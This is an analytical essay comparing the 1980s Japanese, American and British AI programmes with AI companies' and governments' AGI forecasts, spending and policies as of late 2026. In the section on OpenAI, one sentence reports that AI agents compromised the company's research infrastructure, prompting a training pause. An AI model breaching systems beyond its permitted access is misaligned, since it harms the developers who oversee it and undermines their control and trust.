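Plans that depend on several inventions at once are also fragile. Haridi and Sundström thought ICOT's goals were achievable but noted that they required breakthroughs in many areas. If a system needs three separate inventions and each has an even chance of arriving on time, the chance of getting all three is only one in eight. Roland and Shiman, like McCarthy before them, contrast this with Apollo, whose managers had the main components in hand or within reach. Strategic Computing still had to invent many of its components,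 so its "want of connection" was partly a lack of the necessary science.

### Buyers and promises

Companies had little use for much of what the programmes produced. Japanese firms declined to share ICOT's costs, and few British firms turned Alvey's AI research into products. In the United States, Teknowledge wrote its general expert system, ABE, in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted its expert systems in the more widely used C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on a translation. The company later produced a C-compatible version at its own expense, but it never managed to sell ABE commercially.

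Companies were willing to buy AI that solved a particular problem. Digital paid for years of work on XCON because the system saved money. According to Roland and Shiman, the US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. Many customers wanted narrow programs that ran on the computers they already owned, but the national programmes mostly offered general tools, sometimes on special machines. Weak demand is hard to separate from the other causes, since nobody knows how many companies would have bought a cheap machine that could reliably translate or take dictation. It explains why companies did not adopt some of the technology, but not why laboratories with public money failed to make computers see.

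Inflated promises made the results look worse. Roland and Shiman suspect that Strategic Computing was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", although the packaging helped get money from Congress. The press and enthusiastic authors then raised expectations further.

The official goals, such as Japan's translation system and DARPA's cross-country vehicle, were demanding even without the press's talk of human-level intelligence. The projects would still have fallen short, though by less, if they were judged against those goals alone.

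People also stopped counting successful systems as AI, so judging the research programmes only by what was still called AI would make them look somewhat less successful than they were. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, once agreed to help with a system for running an aircraft carrier. When a colleague later asked how much AI it contained, Newell answered "none".

### What speech recognition adds

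DARPA's speech researchers met their targets, though they worked in the same decade as its vision and expert system researchers, under the same changing managers and with similar computers. The main technical difference was that the speech programs learned from recordings. Nobody had to write down every way an American might pronounce "tomato", because the software could estimate the likely sounds from examples. More recordings improved the estimates, and faster computers could handle larger vocabularies and more complicated statistics. More data or faster computers did little for an expert system unless somebody also wrote more rules.

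Roland and Shiman judge that computer vision was the field that improved least from greatly increased computing power. A faster computer could process more images, but the programs did not learn from those images what a road or a shadow looked like.

Speech researchers could also test rival programs on the same recordings and count the wrong words, so they quickly found out which ideas worked. But clear measurement alone was not enough. The land vehicle had exact targets too, set by DARPA for speed and distance, and its engineers responded with narrow solutions that passed the next demonstration. Speech had both a fair test and a method that improved with data, and the record of these programmes can't show how much each contributed.

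Later work on two of Japan's goals, translation and dictation, suggests that learning from data was the better approach. Around 1990, IBM researchers began building translation programs from statistics on millions of sentences in the Canadian parliament's English and French records. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling personal computer software that took dictation at normal speaking speed, using statistical methods like those DARPA had supported. The dictation typewriter in the 1981 plan arrived about five years late, and it used neither an inference machine nor a large base of hand-written knowledge.

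### Whether the ideas were only early

Defenders of the 1980s programmes argue that they were too early rather than wrong. *ARPA and SCI* concludes that many of DARPA's goals were premature. It describes the 1980s vehicles as direct ancestors of the desert races and of Waymo's driverless cars. William Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon had built the first Navlab, led the team whose vehicles came second and third in the 2005 race. Sebastian Thrun later started the Google project that became Waymo.

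Advocates of logic make a similar case. Hewitt blames slow hardware and poor software tools for holding back the successors of his language Planner, and he thinks later progress has made the approach practical. Ueda said in 2018, 25 years after the project ended, that it was too soon to judge ICOT's concepts. He pointed out that ideas from its parallel languages had influenced later ones, including IBM's X10. This is good evidence that ICOT contributed to parallel programming, but it does little to show whether ICOT's approach could have produced the intelligent machines of the 1981 plan.

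Some of the project's goals and assumptions were premature, as the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show. These systems translate, take dictation, describe pictures and write programs from instructions in ordinary language, as the Japanese planners wanted. They also depend on parallel processing, as both ICOT and DARPA expected. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips at once.

Those chips are specialised too, so the history of Lisp machines does not show that specialised hardware always loses. Many descend from graphics processors, which first sold in large numbers for computer games. Those sales paid for much of the early development, while Lisp machines had only a small market of AI researchers. Modern AI chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers, the kind of work that Cooper played down in 1983.

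The planners were wrong about where the knowledge would come from. A language model starts with billions of random numbers and adjusts them as it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Nobody writes its knowledge as a list of rules. AI companies still pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples and grade answers, but a model can generalise from those examples to cases that nobody described. A rule in XCON applied only when its conditions matched. However, XCON could list the rules behind a decision, which a language model cannot do.

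Logic is still useful inside some of these systems. Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry 2 in July 2024 and described it in detail in February 2025, by which time it had solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules to the known facts until they produce nothing new, much as ICOT's theorem prover did. If that does not solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the engine tries again. The model has learned from examples which additions are likely to help, which narrows a search that was too large for earlier programs. The defenders of logic were therefore partly right, since step-by-step inference works well when a trained model guides the search.

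The choice of method depended partly on the available computing power. Learning from data on the modern scale was impossible in the 1980s. The European Union's AI Act pays special attention to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A machine that met DARPA's long-range goal for vision, a trillion operations a second, would need more than 300,000 years to do that many. Researchers also had far less digital text and far fewer digital pictures than today. Writing rules by hand was a reasonable way to get useful results from small computers, as XCON showed.

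If the planners had backed machine learning in 1982, they would probably still have missed most of their 1992 targets. But their programs would have had a better chance of improving as computers got faster and more data became available. Speech recognition improved this way, while XCON needed people to rewrite half its rules every year.

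## What governments and AI companies now plan, and on what evidence

In December 2026 the largest commitments to advanced AI come from companies, and two of them have published dates for what they expect to build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, aims by March 2028 to have an AI system that does its own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government in 2025 that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. Most government programmes have no such date and fund computers, research and wider use of AI, spending that could be worthwhile even if artificial general intelligence never came.

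### The companies' dates

| Forecast or target | Made in | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, closer for Anthropic itself |
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or 2027 | Still open |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
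| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced both of its targets in a livestream. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, added that the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

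On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher due in 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The company released a good deal of data, but most of it shows how much its researchers use AI, not how good the results are. The most useful figures, on finished tasks, show that over six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent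 with the definition, which allows for human direction. But the definition also covers tasks of a few days, and these figures give little evidence of how reliable the intern is on those.

OpenAI's 2028 date is conditional. The company does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help, and it promises to slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. In July 2026 it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. About 85% of that computing power went to other models, so the restriction slowed work on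 Astra much more than it slowed training as a whole.

Anthropic's forecast comes from its reply of 6 March 2025 to a White House request for ideas. Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface that a person can, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

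The company stated this forecast with varying confidence. In the body of the submission, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A summary on Anthropic's website was firmer about the earlier date, with "we expect" in place of "could" and "early 2027" in place of "2027". By August 2026, the company described the forecast more loosely on another page of its website, putting powerful AI "in the next few years" and calling it smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many" fields instead of most. The original forecast can still come true on time.

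At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, Google told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code, so the forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Around the same time, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) later reported the 90% figure for Claude's own code, based on a document Anthropic had filed with the US securities regulator.

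### The money behind the forecasts

Anthropic published that document in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public, and added newer figures on 2 November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

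Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, it would need about 13 years of revenue to cover its $895.4 billion in commitments. Its cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion, about a sixth of the total. But revenue had grown by 47% in three months. Another year of growth at that pace would raise it to about $79 billion a quarter, and the commitments would then equal less than three years of revenue. Anthropic can therefore afford the contracts if demand keeps rising quickly, but they are very dangerous if it levels off. Quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%, and LeMagIT also sees a risk in the company's dependence on a few large, changeable customers.

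A company could sign such contracts without believing in AGI. Nolan reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which the company blamed mainly on buying computing power at short notice. Long contracts are cheaper, and a business with fast-growing sales has an ordinary reason to want them.

However, Anthropic's strategy depends on AI becoming much more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely, reviewed the original filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He worries about the dangers of this plan and thought the filing understated them.

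OpenAI's best-known commitment is Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle launched it at the White House in January 2025. They intend to invest up to $500 billion over four years (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI, SoftBank и Oracle вложат до $500 млрд в ИИ-инфраструктуру США*). By October 2025 OpenAI's wider plans for computing had reached $1.4 trillion.

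Parts of Stargate are well advanced, and builders are at work on a large campus near Abilene, Texas. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed for its contract with OpenAI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*). OpenAI has also leased a campus planned for 10 gigawatts from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

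Electricity may hold the plan back more than money. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected in September 2026 that the site would have computing power equal to 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2028. Two weeks later, *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate* (2026), from the Vietnamese technology website GenK, reported that late power connections in New Mexico had led Oracle to issue a force majeure notice, which a company uses to try to excuse a delay it could not control. GenK's is a secondary report, but ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) had already described serious risks to the project in July, eighteen months after the launch.

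Anthropic had raised the same problem with the White House in 2025. It projected that training a single leading model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, and asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by that year.

### What the United States government has planned

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has made the most direct official call for AGI. In November 2024, it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

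The recommendation makes sense only if AGI is close enough to race for, but the commission gave no date or budget. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission offered little evidence of a Chinese programme to build it.

President Trump made the same comparison a year later for a different purpose. His executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, described a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use the models to suggest and run experiments. The subjects include nuclear energy, new materials, biotechnology and chips.

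The order sets no target for AGI. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years, or about 7% growth a year. That would be a remarkable achievement for research policy, but it would be a modest goal for a country that expected millions of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners within two years. The order also provided no funding. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for the work, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's commitments.

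The White House's main AI policy document is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, for which Anthropic sent in a submission. The plan has three parts, according to a hearing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026): innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Officials adopted several ideas that Anthropic had also proposed, such as faster permits for data centres and government testing of advanced models for security risks, but not its forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. American policy is to win a race in AI, and it does not depend on how soon anyone reaches AGI.

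### Britain, China and Japan

Among the leaders of these governments, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has come closest to treating a drastic change in AI as imminent. In a statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control of AI.

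Burnham's response is rules and diplomacy, with no large research programme. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. He is planning for the possibility of self-improving AI, but his statement is not a forecast, because a government can sensibly prepare for an event it thinks unlikely.

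China's national plans focus mostly on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's 2017 plan, which predates the first large language models, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the council published its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting these targets requires cheap and useful AI, but not AGI.

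In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind used in today's chatbots. There is stronger evidence of a race to AGI among Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective in AI. Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

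Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. The law promotes research and use, contains no fines, and set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The Cabinet approved a basic plan under the law on 23 December 2025. The ministers' main concern was that Japan had fallen behind. A government survey had found that only about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Under the plan, the government aims to eventually raise Japan's share to 80% and to make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

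METI, the successor to the ministry that ran the Fifth Generation project, funds Japanese AI models. Its budget for the year from April 2026 included ¥387.3 billion (about $2.5 billion) for domestic models, the data to train them and "physical AI", which mainly means robots. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that support for a new domestic model developer could reach ¥1 trillion over five years. The ministry's reasons, which do not depend on AGI being near, are that Japan should not rely wholly on foreign models and that its manufacturers own valuable factory data.

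### Evidence that AGI is near

People who expect AGI soon usually point to rising benchmark scores, proofs that solve famous math problems, growing revenue and use, and the amount of research AI already does inside AI labs.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, developed an influential way to measure their progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated how long a task, measured by the time people took, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour for the best model then available. If the trend continues, models will eventually handle projects that take people months. However, a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the researchers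 chose tasks with clear right answers.

Progress on newer tests has been even faster. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to expose what AI could not do. It places a model in small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

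The most striking individual results are in mathematics. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later they had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November.

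These proofs are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. In at least one difficult discipline, AI now works at the level Anthropic described in 2025. But mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. In medicine or business strategy, it may take years to find out whether an answer was right.

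Revenue is a different kind of evidence, since customers have their own reasons to check whether a product works. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. This shows that many people and companies find current models useful. It can't show how far the models are from AGI, because customers would also pay for a very good tool that never did more than help them.

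Evidence from inside the AI laboratories is the most relevant to what happens next, because progress could speed up further if AI can take over AI research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. At the start of the year, the typical researcher used agents only modestly.

This figure measures time, not results. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as much as one that spends them making a discovery. OpenAI also warned that the parts of research that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit the rest, as will the supply of computing power. If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at the old speed, the project takes 28% of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the project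 would be only five times as fast. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

### Evidence for slower change

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch AI's staff graded the answers by hand against the standard they would expect of a colleague. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

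The models had weaknesses that matter in research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two of the Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's test covers one organisation's work, and its staff may be demanding judges. The result is still important because the test used realistic tasks and the newest public models. It also gives a reason to be careful with benchmarks, since Fable and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests but were 17 points apart on the organisation's real work.

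Outside forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. In April and May 2026 it asked a panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

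Those dates would be later if they allowed for the chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. But AI could take over most research and office work long before it reached the milestone, which requires beating the best people in every such occupation. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and model releases.

Forecasters of this kind have underestimated AI before. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This was only one question, but it is a reason not to treat the panel's dates as a neutral standard for judging whether the companies are rash.

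People who work at AI companies are more confident. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 39% of American adults expected this, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. One such discovery would be much easier to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, so a person could expect the discovery by 2030 and the milestone in 2050 without contradiction.

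Some of the disagreement is still real, because Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines is hard to reconcile with a wait of more than twenty years for AI that surpasses good professionals. Company staff see new models before anyone else and know how quickly their own work is changing, but they also own shares whose value depends on success, and people who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to join such a company. The leaders of the laboratories don't all agree either. In March 2025, the month of Anthropic's submission, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI five to ten years away, according to CNBC.

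## How today's confidence compares with that of the 1980s

The AI companies of 2026 have committed far more money than any of the three national programmes did, and their forecasts are for nearer dates. They also have much better evidence that their technology works. The table compares institutional confidence in the two periods, meaning what an organisation stakes on a forecast and how it prepares for being wrong.

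| | National programmes of the 1980s | AI companies in 2026 | Governments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How definite is the date? | Fixed terms of five to ten years, but no date for human-level AI | March 2028 for an AI researcher (OpenAI); late 2026 or 2027 for "powerful AI" (Anthropic) | Usually no date for AGI |
| How much money? | Japan: at most 0.25% of its electronics industry's yearly research spending | Anthropic: commitments worth 13 years of revenue at the latest rate | US Genesis Mission: about $320 million at first |
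| Whose money? | Mostly taxpayers'; British companies were to pay £150 million of £350 million | Investors', lenders' and customers' | Taxpayers' |
| How many methods? | Japan: one. US and Britain: several, though most of their AI relied on hand-written rules | Mostly one: large neural networks trained on data | Mostly the same one |
| When would failure show? | In yearly demonstrations (US) or at the end of a stage (Japan) | Within months for products, later for AGI | After several years |
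| Who judges progress? | Sponsors and their guests (Japan), hired academics (Britain), no published official assessment (US) | The companies, their customers and outside testers | Officials and legislatures |
| Who can stop? | The sponsor, by ending the budget | Managers and investors, but long contracts remain | Ministers and legislatures |

The biggest difference is in spending. The Fifth Generation project's largest annual budget was ¥7.2 billion, about 0.0015% of Japan's economic output at the time, which was roughly ¥470 trillion. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* puts the peak annual cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American output, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and that of the Apollo programme at about 0.8%. If Stargate's backers spend the full $500 billion evenly over four years, this one private venture will cost $125 billion a year, about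 the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project at its peak and more than 250 times the share Japan spent on its project.

Gwern, who reviewed Roland and Shiman's history, believes the two historians thought the obstacles of the 1980s were too large for a programme that was small compared with the world economy. Stargate is not small, which removes one possible reason for expecting the same result. But money helps only if it can buy what is missing, and DARPA could buy faster computers without getting a general vision program. Today's companies can buy progress more directly, because neural networks have usually improved with more computing power and data. Nobody knows whether this will continue until AGI is reached.

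### The case that the two periods are alike

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks wrote an essay about hype in AI when he was a young professor at MIT in the 1980s. When he reread it 37 years later, he thought the cycle of hype had not changed. He wrote that each new group of enthusiasts sincerely believes it has solved AI for good, and he sees the same belief in today's excitement about generative AI and humanoid robots. If he is right, the sincerity of people in AI laboratories is little evidence that their forecasts are correct. But Brooks also wrote that his own optimism about AI in the 1980s had turned out to be well founded.

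Early successes encouraged large hopes in both periods. In the blog essay *We Have Been Here Before*, Silva describes how MYCIN's diagnoses and XCON's savings for Digital convinced sceptics before the Japanese and American programmes began. Japan's planners extrapolated from a few such programs to "consultant systems for all mankind". Today, anyone who extends METR's trend from tasks that take hours to projects that take months also assumes that progress on one kind of problem will carry over to harder ones.

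The early successes are much broader this time, however. MYCIN could not configure a computer, so its results on meningitis were weak evidence of what the method could do elsewhere. Researchers can now test a single model on law, medicine, mathematics and programming. In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided general intelligence into ten mental abilities, based on a well-tested theory of human cognition, and scored AI models on them. According to Fortune (2026), the best model the team tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 57%, far below a well-educated adult. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is now old, but the test still gives a fixed standard for measuring how much is left to do. The Japanese planners had no such standard when they wrote of approaching human intelligence.

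Sceptics' evidence has also gone out of date quickly. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years but still scored only about 5% on the ARC reasoning test. Fourteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series.

Another similarity is fear of a rival, as American officials now talk about China much as their predecessors talked about Japan. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* opens with clips of cabinet members, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (2026), an article from The Diplomat, takes a 1988 warning about Japan by the columnist Jack Anderson and changes only the names, and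 the result reads like a current attack on China. Frey's *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) makes the same comparison.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* acknowledges that some people who promote the race are sincere, but says others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. It also argues that the story of a race may misrepresent what China is doing. Cooper and Kahn set a precedent when they kept citing the Japanese threat to Congress after deciding that Japan was far behind.

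China is a more serious competitor in AI than Japan was. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), the historian Colin Garvey considered the Japanese threat empty but thought the Chinese one might have some substance. A strong rival is a reason to keep up, but its strength is very little evidence about whether AGI is near. The two ideas are easy to confuse. The Hamiltonian Journal, for example, described the Genesis Mission as the Trump administration's recognition that the race for AGI is central to world politics, although the order that created the mission sets no target for AGI.

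The rivalry has also revived the idea of an AI project modeled on Apollo, which McCarthy rejected in 1983. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend Apollo as a better model than the Manhattan Project for a national AGI project because it involved the whole of society. McCarthy objected that Apollo's managers knew how to reach their goal and AI researchers did not. Today's researchers have a clearer idea of what to try next, since larger models have kept getting better, but involving more of society would not show whether larger models will be enough.

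In both periods, promoters have also judged the results. Feigenbaum praised the Japanese project in an invited speech at the 1981 Tokyo conference. According to Garvey, he then returned home and visited computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Ten years after his book about the threat, he evaluated the project in Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*. OpenAI likewise set the goal for its research intern in 2025 and announced in 2026 that it had met that goal by its own definition.

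Outsiders can now check more for themselves. Organisations such as METR and Epoch AI test the models, a computer can verify each step of a proof, and dissatisfied customers can leave. These checks are good for judging finished products but less useful for judging how much AI speeds up research inside OpenAI. That speedup matters more for the 2028 target, and OpenAI mostly measures it itself.

The 1980s projects also changed their targets. By 1987 Fuchi no longer counted machine translation as a direct part of the Fifth Generation project, and DARPA ended up building computers for science instead of machine intelligence. Anthropic's forecast has changed less, though its wording has become looser.

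Sceptics can also change the standard by which they judge AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. Garvey treats these as broken promises. Computers have since done all three, but none beat the world chess champion until 1997, and the theorems AI proved in 2026 came much later still. Simon and Newell correctly predicted what machines could eventually do, but their timing was wrong by decades. A forecast of AGI by 2028 could likewise be right about what machines will do but give too early a date.

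### The case that they are different

The historian Thomas Haigh compared the two periods in "Artificial Intelligence Then and Now", published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025. He described the older AI as mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely used outside the laboratory, and the newer AI as mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely used. He called language models "engines of bullshit" and thought faith in AGI was driving the investment. The errors he found in ChatGPT came from models that are now well out of date, but his comparison of funding and use is still accurate.

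One of the best reasons to expect a different outcome this time is that today's AI companies signed their largest contracts after millions of people had used their products and outsiders had tested them on a wide range of tasks. MITI, by contrast, committed itself to logic programming on parallel machines before anyone had run large logic programs that way. However, much of the money in today's contracts is for data centres and models that do not exist yet. Tests of the 2026 models are good evidence that the next ones will be useful, but weaker evidence that any of them will be AGI.

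Expert systems had paying customers too, so this difference between the two periods is less decisive than it seems. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column in the same magazine, Haigh explains that the expert systems market collapsed because programs that were supposed to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few companies could afford that many. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which start-ups turned into products at about the same time. Companies found databases much easier to manage, and they became a standard part of business.

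Language models are closer to databases in this respect. The developer maintains the model, and customers can give it instructions in ordinary language, so a sudden collapse in demand like that of the late 1980s is less likely. But steady demand doesn't bring AGI any closer. Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies by selling databases, and people didn't take its revenue as a sign that intelligent machines were near.

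Investors can also lose money on a technology that succeeds. Haigh gives the example of American railways, which transformed the country after European investors had paid for far too many of them. Another is Cisco, a maker of computer networking equipment that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, its sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies. A fall in the value of AI companies would therefore be poor evidence that AI had failed, just as their rise is poor evidence that AGI is near.

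Today's hardware is more adaptable than ICOT's. Hideto Tomabechi, who says he took part in the Japanese project from Carnegie Mellon, criticised its priorities on the radio in August 2026. According to InterFM's *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026), he thought the right order was mathematics, then algorithms, then hardware to run them efficiently. Japan found it easier to fund visible machines, so the machines became the goal. He remembers a budget well above the official figures, but a similar worry led Toda, at the 1981 panel, to advise starting with applications.

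The graphics chips in modern data centres can run many kinds of neural network and scientific simulation. If language models stop improving, the chips' owners can use them for another method, provided it also needs large amounts of parallel arithmetic. This gives the owners some protection against choosing the wrong method, but not against building too much capacity, because the chips wear out or become outdated within years whether or not anyone needs them.

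Even so, Frey thinks the industry is too concentrated. He argues that central coordination works well for a country that is catching up, but badly when nobody knows what to build. Japanese manufacturers put about two-thirds of their research into improving how they made things, and lost ground when software became more important. Frey does not discuss the Fifth Generation project, but it fits his argument. He sees a few large firms now competing to scale up similar models, with Nvidia selling about 92% of the specialised processors they train on.

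Today's AI companies came to share one method because it kept outperforming the others, which is a much better reason to rely on a method than ICOT had when it chose one in advance. But if that method stops producing progress, nearly all of the companies will be affected at once.

### Finding out sooner and stopping later

Companies now learn quickly when a forecast is wrong. By September 2025, six months after Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the industry's code, it was clear that it was not. Warnings in the 1980s took longer to confirm. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's vehicles and the Japanese project failed, the start-ups closed and funding for AI disappeared. He called this unlikely, but according to Haigh, much of it was happening by the end of the decade.

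Knowing about a failure is useful only if someone can act on it. The main contract for DARPA's land vehicle was worth $10.6 million, and the agency could abandon the vehicle and continue its many other projects. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed about $895 billion, so even if it changes its methods or delays a model, it still has to pay its suppliers or renegotiate with them. OpenAI showed with its Astra model that a company can slow down one system, but cutting total spending is much harder.

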